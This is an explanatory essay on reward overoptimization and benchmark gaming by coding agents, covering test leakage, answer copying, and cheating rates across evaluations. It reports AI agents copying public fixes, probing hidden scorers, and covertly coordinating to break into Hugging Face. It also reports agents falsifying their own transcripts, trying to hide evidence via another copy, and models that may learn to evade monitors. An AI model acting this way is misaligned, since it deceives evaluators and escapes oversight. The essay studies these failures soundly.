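METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large, mature projects, which had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on each task without seeing the developers' tests, and 38 percent of its attempts passed them. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks, checking for five kinds of problem. They judged that none of the 15 was ready to merge. Counting the problems separately for patches that failed and passed the tests gives:

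| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other code quality problems | 7 | 2 |

The tests were informative about the first problem and almost uninformative about the others, though this is based on only four passing patches. One of them added a function for slicing text that treats an emoji as a single character. It passed all 26 tests and behaved like the human version, but it ignored an existing helper function, added unnecessary checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that this patch needed 15 more minutes of work. The average for the four was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers took. These are rough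 estimates by METR's staff, who were not the projects' maintainers.

METR (2026) then recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell them which patches were written by AI. It asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

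The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. This is the baseline for human work, and it shows how much such decisions vary. A study that Wu and colleagues review also found disagreement among developers. In it, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judging each patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

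METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50. The adjusted rate averaged 24.2 points below the test pass rate, and the unadjusted rate averaged 34.9 points below it. These figures imply that, before adjustment, maintainers accepted about 40 percent of the AI patches that passed the tests. From the adjusted rates, METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

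The size of the gap depends on a baseline from only 47 patches. The true human rate could plausibly lie between 54 and 80 percent, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. At 54 percent the gap would still be about 16 points. The setup may also have affected the comparison. Reviewers might have recognized the human patches, which were already in the projects, and they had no automatic checks to run. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Newer models might do better.

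The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. How well a hidden suite stands in for maintainers' judgement therefore depends on the project, even within a single benchmark.

Maintainers gave their main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue, contained bugs or broke unrelated code, which better tests could in principle catch. Other rejections concerned code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. No test of a program's output can catch these problems, because two patches that behave identically on every input get the same result. Claude Opus 4 improved on its predecessor mainly by passing tests that its predecessor had failed, but with patches of poor code quality. GPT-5's patches had substantially more quality problems than the Anthropic models' did.

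If developers were optimizing models for tests at the expense of everything else, test scores should rise faster than acceptance rates from one model to the next. METR found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the study can't establish whether the gap is growing.

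## How a withheld signal stops being withheld

A hidden test suite detects overoptimization only while the optimizer gets no information from it, however closely the suite matches maintainers' judgement. Developers can leak that information by accident when they use hidden scores to choose between models. The answers can also reach a model through the public web or its training data, and a capable agent may search for them.

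### Choosing models by their hidden score

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a coding model, runs each on 100 hidden tasks and releases the one with the highest score. Suppose also that all 20 would solve 60 percent of such tasks in the long run. Chance moves a score on 100 tasks by about 4.9 points, and the best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.9 times that far above the true rate. The released model would therefore score about 69 percent on the hidden tasks but 60 percent on fresh ones. No model saw the hidden tasks, but the developer has carried out best-of-n with the hidden score as the proxy. (Versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks, so the real overstatement would be smaller.)

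Combining information from many hidden scores can do much more damage. Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The reusable holdout*. Each example in their data had 10,000 random numbers and a label set by a coin flip, so no rule could predict new labels correctly more than half the time. A simulated analyst had 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 as the holdout, or withheld set.

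The analyst measured how each of the 10,000 variables correlated with the label in both sets. It kept the variables whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least one standard error from zero, then predicted the label by a vote among them. The predictions were right on about 63 percent of the holdout examples, although they could do no better than 50 percent on new ones.

A useless variable passes the filter with a probability of 2 × 0.159², or 5 percent, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass. Each correlates with the holdout labels by only about 0.015, but in a vote of 500 these chance correlations add up faster than the noise does. On average, the vote total is √500 × 0.015, or about 0.34, standard deviations on the correct side, so the vote is right on 63 percent of the holdout. The best of 10,000 random rules would score only about 52 percent on the same holdout, so most of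 the inflation comes from combining the answers.

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy called Thresholdout. Instead of seeing the holdout directly, the analyst sends each question to a program that computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout. If the two answers are close, the program returns the training answer, which tells the analyst nothing new. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added. In the coin-flip experiment, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but much faster with the number of times the two answers differ by more than the threshold.

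That condition limits its use for code. It suits hidden tests that are a random sample of the same suite as the visible ones, as in EvilGenie. SpecBench's hidden tests are harder than its visible ones by design, so the two pass rates would often differ, which would quickly use up the allowance.

### Why Kaggle's test sets held up

People reuse test sets all the time, often without serious harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar, Recht and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the machine-learning site Kaggle. Throughout a competition, entrants can submit predictions and see their score on one part of the test data, which sets a public ranking. A second part, used only once, decides the final ranking. If entrants had overfitted to the public part, their scores should have dropped on the second, but the paper found little evidence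 of substantial overfitting.

The two papers, both co-written by Hardt, are consistent because the 2015 experiment shows what a determined analyst could do, while the Kaggle study shows what entrants actually did.

Kaggle entrants had good reasons not to behave like the simulated analyst. Prizes depend on the private score, so entrants who fit the public data too closely hurt their own chances. Kaggle also usually limits daily submissions. Entrants share ideas, but most work from their own scores, so a thousand teams do not pool their scores as one analyst would.

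An automated optimizer rewarded on the hidden score has none of these restraints. It can make thousands of attempts, each building on the last, and it gains nothing from doing well on data outside the suite. The Kaggle result is therefore reassuring about researchers who occasionally check a shared benchmark, but much less so about a training run or search that is scored on the same hidden suite at every step.

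Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less effective, because the model may keep misbehaving in ways the monitor no longer detects.

### Scores after the answers were closed off

In benchmarks built from open-source projects, the developers' fix is already public. An agent that finds it will pass the hidden tests, and the gap between visible and hidden test scores will be zero. The code may even be correct, and a user who only wants a bug fixed may be happy with it, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model can solve such problems itself.

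One of the training runs at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, improved by 20 percent on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64 percent would have put the model first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the jump made them suspicious because the model had not improved on other benchmarks. Those benchmarks in effect served as a second withheld signal. The model was finding the official fixes in the copies of the projects it had been given.

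After the Poolside team closed that leak, the agents looked for the solutions online. The team couldn't block the whole web, because many tasks need it and searching for context is part of an engineer's job. In one case an agent found published code for a similar problem and used it as inspiration, which the team did not think it could dismiss as cheating. Telling the agents not to copy solutions measurably reduced copying but did not end it. The post gives no score for the run after the fixes, so it doesn't show how much of the jump was real.

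Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, did measure the difference. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes rerunning two benchmarks after removing the projects' later history and restricting internet access. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages, include OpenAI's models:

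| Model (effort setting) | Usual access | Restricted access | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Leaks distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with usual access but by only 6.0 with restricted access, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5 went from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to 4.5 behind. Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it recommends private benchmarks like its own, though its model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

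Jain also had a language model read 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-Bench Pro without telling it which had passed. It judged that Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63 percent of the successful runs, or about 400. When the leaks were closed, the score fell by the equivalent of only about 100 tasks. If Opus had retrieved the fix for all of the lost tasks, it could still solve roughly three quarters of the 400 without retrieving it.

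Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, saw something similar while preparing a repaired version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model had copied the published fix word for word on 351 tasks that it solved. With the site that hosts the fixes blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two thirds. Models evidently copy answers to some problems they could have solved, so counting all copied answers as successes, or all as failures, mismeasures ability. Both estimates are rough, because a model's results vary from run to run and restricting access can also remove legitimate help.

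Some models look up fixes online more often than others. Cursor's auditor found that Opus 4.8 had done so in 57 percent of its runs. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for the newer Claude Opus 5, only 32 of 642 runs (5 percent) contacted a site that hosts code. The lower rate may reflect a real improvement, but the two companies used different instructions and tools. Jain also notes that attempts became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

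Dan and colleagues now let the agent connect only to the language model itself, and they grade its patch on a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy exposed a few submissions by Gemini 3.8 Flash, Opus 5 and an open model called Inkling that had passed only because of changes outside the patch. Under these rules Opus 5 scored 99.4 percent. Scores on the new version are high partly because the team also repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, many of which had faulty tests. Closing leaks lowers scores and repairing tests raises them, so comparing the old and new versions can't isolate either effect.

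The repaired tests can still be gamed. Rajan found incorrect patches that pass the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

Other checks have found smaller effects. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Scale AI found that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered a model's performance by about 15 percent. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of Cybench, a set of security challenges, in which 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4 percent) involved searching for public solutions or overwriting tests. Leakage rates on one benchmark therefore don't reliably predict rates on another.

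### Answers already inside the model

Restricting access during a test does nothing about answers that a model saw in training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their benchmark, where the public fixes are older than the models they tested. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured what share of common test sets had leaked into four base models, which are language models before any fine-tuning. The results differ enormously:

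| Test set | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python exercises) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| HumanEval+ (the same, with more tests) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

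These figures measure how much of a test set leaked, not how much the leak raised a score. They still matter to anyone using such a set as a withheld signal, because HumanEval may be a nearly fair test of one of these models and mostly a memory test for another, and the pass rate alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Systems that look for the signal

Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, because the models of 2022 were too weak for it. Evaluations in 2026 show that leading agents can target the withheld signal. None of these evaluations measured how a gold score changes with KL divergence, so they don't test whether Gao and colleagues' formulas still hold.

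An attack on the withheld signal looks different from the failures in the earlier experiments. The lookup-table compiler had a gap of 97 points between its visible and hidden test scores. An agent that gets hold of the hidden tests can pass both suites, so a more successful attack produces a smaller gap and a healthier-looking run.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half of the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run in the same agent program. In some cases the model had obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

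| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of them as robust. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model could not have completed the task honestly, but the experiments with copied fixes suggest that it often could have. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains the very wide interval. Counting the cheats as successes treats cheating as evidence of ability. METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, to judge that the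 model was not far beyond its rivals.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents went much further while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied the records on OpenAI's premises (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

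OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems. Among the 533 agents active on the board in that period, over 90 percent quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was out of scope and unethical.

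The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check whether they had found them by the intended route, and they hoped to learn how to pass that check. Although the scoring was secret, the agents optimized against their guess about it, and that guess gave them a reason to break into another company's systems.

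Many of the agents who started this had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and only a few percent of the agents launched ever used the board. Both facts limit what we can infer from the incident about how often agents attack scorers during ordinary work. The incident also raises doubts about detecting cheating from transcripts, because a judge that reads them, the usual fallback when hidden tests fail, depends on their being accurate. At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the observed falsification was small in scale, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

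### How much the rates vary

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, meaning it broke a task's rules or went outside its scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1 percent. AISI used a language model to find the attempts and treats its rates as lower bounds.

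More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI infers that training methods matter as well as ability. Asking the models about cheating was a poor substitute for monitoring them, because they did not reliably admit to it and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. In one evaluation, which AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model tried so persistently to reach AISI's own evaluation systems that it set off a security alert, though it caused no damage.

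The widest comparison is *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It tested nine agents on assignments in ten categories, from mathematical research to board games. In most assignments, the context made clear that the agent should do its own work, but a clue led to a reference answer or other forbidden help. Finding the clue did not count as cheating, but acting on it did, even if the agent gained nothing. Sycophancy was instead scored by how far an agent's estimates shifted towards the user's views.

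| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 15% |

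A developer who tested GPT-6 Sol only on software would have found no cheating, although its average cheating rate across the ten categories is 72 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 has by far the lowest overall rate but used the forbidden help in most of the mathematical tasks.

The overall rates probably overstate how often these agents cheat on ordinary work, because several of the tasks cannot be completed honestly. In the jigsaw task, for instance, the checker rejects the correct number of pieces and accepts only a planted number. In the writing task, only text that matches the reference almost exactly can earn a tie. Phan and colleagues tried to make success look possible so that agents would not dismiss the task as broken, but an honest agent still fails repeatedly. The benchmark mostly measures how agents respond to that failure, under conditions similar to those that arose by accident in the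 AISI and ExploitGym cases.

Wording and software also affect the results. Adding the sentence "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4 to 4.2 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0 to 16.3, but raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 74.9 to 79.6. Not counting sycophancy, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases in its developer's own agent program and 96.6 percent in a general-purpose one. Agents that said they suspected the task was a test of honesty cheated more often than those that didn't (74.6 against 62.3 percent), so suspicion alone did not prevent cheating. Harder tasks may have prompted both the suspicion and the cheating.

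### What a falling rate could mean

A newer model sometimes cheats less than its predecessor. On the nine CheatBench categories other than sycophancy, Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8 percent and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11 percent, both in the same company's agent program. This is the clearest improvement between successive models in these results.

The longer trend is the opposite. Phan and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, on four of the tasks and compared them with later models from the same companies. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted less often on the ones they found. Only the first difference is one of ability. The older models were still not consistently honest. GPT-5 cheated on 95 percent of the photograph-location tasks and 5 percent of the protein-design tasks.

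Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted. A falling score could mean that training has made the model more honest, that the model has learned to recognise planted opportunities, or that it cheats in ways the judges miss. METR raised the same concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse, and it credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already shared incidents with METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR added that an evaluation before release cannot settle which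 explanation is right, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

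## Detecting overoptimization when no withheld signal exists

A developer training a model for real users usually has no gold score or answer key. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide when to stop training or to detect overoptimization, but all of them still need some knowledge of the true reward.

### Stopping at a budget from earlier experiments

The simplest substitute is a divergence budget, where the developer stops optimizing at the KL divergence at which gold scores peaked in an earlier experiment. That experiment must have used a similar proxy, optimizer and task, with outputs scored by a gold model or by people.

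Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, a run that stops at x times the peak's distance d gets x(1 − log x) of the best possible gain. Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence keeps 95 percent of that gain, and stopping at double keeps 92 percent. Stopping at a tenth of the ideal divergence still keeps 68 percent, but stopping at ten times the ideal leaves the model worse than before training, by about half of the best gain. If the formula holds that far out, a developer who is unsure should stop early.

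*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recommends increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. This rule needs no gold curve, but the developer has to guess p. A bad guess has a fairly small effect because the budget depends on the logarithm of p. With 300,000 comparisons, a p of 0.01 instead of 1 lowers the theory's limit on useful optimization only from 13.3 to 8.7 nats. However, the theory doesn't predict how much true reward would fall under a larger budget.

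Even a correct KL budget can allow gaming, because KL divergence measures how far a model has moved but not in what direction. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can adopt a sycophantic tone with little effect on its total divergence. If one in twenty of the original model's answers flattered the user, a model that always flatters could have a divergence of only log 20, or about 3 nats, well inside a budget of 10 nats.

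The fat-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied are worse, because a KL penalty doesn't stop a policy from exploiting them. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may have such errors, though the reward models they measured did not appear to.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a rule that provably stops optimization of the proxy before the true reward can fall. The rule requires an upper limit on how much the proxy and the true reward differ.

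One can represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function is then an arrow pointing in the direction in which total reward rises fastest. The angle θ between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow measures how much the two disagree.

The possible policies fill a region with flat walls. An optimizer moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it hits a wall, then slides along the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy. Each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises less for each unit of distance. Suppose the path is now at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, and the true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's. The path could then be as much as φ + θ away from the true reward's direction, and the true reward falls if that angle exceeds 90 degrees.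 The proxy rises at cos φ of its maximum rate, so the developer should stop once that fraction drops below sin θ. This threshold is 17 percent if θ is 10 degrees and 50 percent if θ is 30 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. With the rule, it never fell, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule loses this much because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

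The guarantee holds only if the limit on θ is at least as large as the actual angle. A limit that is too high is safe but gives up some reward, while one that is too low may let the true reward fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues knew the angle because they had constructed both rewards. They suggest that a developer could estimate it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward.

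But experts can only judge outputs that already exist, and θ has to cover policies that the optimizer has not yet reached. ROUGE, for example, agreed slightly with Stiennon and colleagues' labellers at first, but stopped agreeing once the summaries came from optimized policies. The rule also requires knowing how often a policy visits each situation, which is hard to estimate in large environments.

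### Comparing a model with a trusted one

Another approach looks for unusual behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, mostly by changing the size of their neural networks. As capability increased, the true reward fell with five of the proxies, abruptly in four of these cases once the agents reached a certain level of capability.

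In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so its passengers never arrived, but the average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down.

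A developer who extrapolated from the smaller networks in Pan's experiments would not have predicted the abrupt changes in the larger ones. A budget taken from a smaller model is therefore risky, even though Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. However, these changes occurred between networks of different sizes, and not necessarily within one training run.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could find the bad policies without seeing the true reward. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have verified as acceptable though not the best possible. It runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the same situation. It scores the unknown policy by the average or the range of these differences.

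The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random bad policy as more unusual than a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The columns differ in how the detector measures the difference between two sets of probabilities (Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger) and in how it combines the results:

| Simulation and flaw in the proxy | Bad policies / all | Jensen-Shannon, average | Hellinger, average | Hellinger, range |
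|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 / 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, only part of the road measured | 9 / 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute | 7 / 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 / 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 / 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and the best detector for COVID was among the worst on the task where the proxy measured only part of the road. A developer would therefore not know in advance which one to use. The samples are also small, with only 21 pairs of a bad and an acceptable policy in the first row, so each pair accounts for almost 5 percentage points of the score.

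A developer must also choose a threshold for how unusual a policy has to be before the detector flags it. Pan and colleagues report the best F-1 score over all possible thresholds. This score combines the share of flagged policies that are bad with the share of bad policies that are flagged. In the first row, the best score for all three detectors was 0.824. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, because seven of them are bad and none of those would be missed.

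A policy that differs from the trusted one isn't necessarily faulty. An agent that found a better way to merge would also look unusual. This method therefore requires some way to judge the policies it flags, as well as a trusted policy whose true reward is known to be acceptable.

Wang and colleagues describe one detector that tracks the overall activity in the language model's final layer, which reportedly drops sharply when the model ignores the user's request and relies on a template that the reward model scores highly. Another changes either the formatting or the substance of an answer and checks which change affects the reward more. The first requires the original model to be a sound baseline, and the second requires someone to know which changes are cosmetic. Both could lose their value if developers train against them, as happened with OpenAI's monitor.

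### Random audits

A developer who can afford a little ground truth can spend it on random audits. An expert takes one output at random and spends as long as necessary to determine whether it is gamed. If a share r of outputs is gamed and the auditor recognizes a share s of the gamed ones, the chance of finding at least one in n audits is

1 − (1 − rs)ⁿ

Suppose 2 percent of outputs are gamed and the auditor always recognizes them. Each audit has a 98 percent chance of finding nothing, and 0.98 multiplied by itself 149 times is 0.049. So 149 audits give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. If the auditor misses half of the gamed outputs, each audit finds one only 1 percent of the time, and the chance falls to 78 percent:

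| Gamed outputs that the auditor recognizes | Chance of finding at least one in 149 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 149 |
| 50% | 78% | 299 |
| 35% | 65% | 427 |
| 10% | 26% | 1,497 |

The middle rows are realistic for hurried reviewers, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved about half of the wrong programs and two thirds of the wrong reading answers after the model was trained. Gaming and error are different, but the effect on an audit would be similar. The audit would be less likely to find a problem because the model had become more convincing, even if the number of gamed outputs had not changed.

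An audit that finds no gaming must also be corrected for what the auditor misses. If a perfect auditor checks 149 outputs and finds no gaming, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of outputs are gamed. If the auditor misses half of the gamed outputs, the same result rules out only rates above 4 percent. A second person checking the same outputs helps if the misses are careless, but not if both people miss the same kinds of gaming.

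Random audits can find common failures but are poor at tracking changes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the gaming rate from 2 to 4 percent between two versions of a model, a developer needs about 1,100 error-free audits of each version. Random audits are also nearly useless for rare failures, since a fault in one output in 100,000 takes about 300,000 audits to find reliably. Checking mainly the outputs with the highest proxy scores can reduce the number of audits needed if gaming is concentrated there. For example, if 2 percent of outputs are gamed and all of them are in the top tenth, then 20 percent of that tenth is gamed, and 14 audits of it will probably find a case. If the gaming is elsewhere, this approach will find less than a random sample would, so some of the audits should remain random.

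### The dispute over trial and error

All of these methods fit into a strategy of releasing a system, looking for failures and training them away. OpenAI's early-2025 post on safety defends this strategy in general. Hubinger gives the strongest defence of using it against reward hacking, but that argument holds only while people can read and judge what a system did.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) accepts that trial and error works in most technical fields. Wentworth argues that if it also works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives, because people can fix the problems they see. Those who want to reduce the risk of extinction should therefore concentrate on the cases where it fails. One basic way it can fail is that a problem stays hidden because it looks like success, so nobody fixes it.

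Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argued in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that machine learning makes it easier to achieve goals people can measure, such as persuading someone, than goals they can't, such as helping that person find out what is true. He expected this difference to grow gradually, so people may not notice the failure.

Suppose a model has 100 faults, 50 obvious and 50 that look fine to the people checking. Each round of checks catches 90 percent of the remaining obvious faults and 10 percent of the others, and training removes whatever the checks catch. On average, three rounds find 50, 9 and 4.5 faults. The number found per round falls by 91 percent, but 36.5 faults remain, nearly all of them the kind that look fine. This process has improved the model considerably, but it has also made the checks a poor guide to the faults that are left.

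Defenders of trial and error can fairly cite Gao and colleagues' smooth gold reward curves, Khalifa and colleagues' success in preventing hacking by removing a few bad examples, and OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update. But in each case someone had information the proxy didn't provide, from a gold model, an exact check or user complaints, so these cases support trial and error combined with an independent check.

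The critics can cite Pan and colleagues' results against the claim that failures always appear gradually. For hidden failures, they can cite Wen and colleagues' programming experiment and, with less confidence, the reading experiment. They can also cite Hu and colleagues' work, in which models left hacks out of their explanations. Researchers found all of these hidden failures because they had an answer key, so the results show that people can miss such failures but not how often developers miss them in practice.

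Developers may learn from earlier, smaller failures even if they have to prevent some future failure on the first attempt. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth, explores whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully improve it until it always accepts correction. The post concludes that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

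### Fixed objectives and catastrophic outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the critics a mathematical argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever best satisfies a proxy fixed in advance. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning that it scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two levels. The upper level is what the best policy would achieve with no knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences, roughly the result of doing nothing useful. The lower level is the result of skilfully pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want.

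Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward increases with fewer outages and better results in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do serious damage, because it would rarely get a change accepted. Marklund and colleagues agree that a developer can usually patch any one failure after identifying it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

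Their main theorem concerns how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. That amount, in bits, is at least

(1/p) × D(v ‖ q)

Here v is the safety threshold and q is a number slightly above the average result of pursuing an unrelated goal. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and q. p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about the outcome it can achieve most reliably. When p is small, the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

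With v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons, more than 10,000 times as many as in the largest dataset in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

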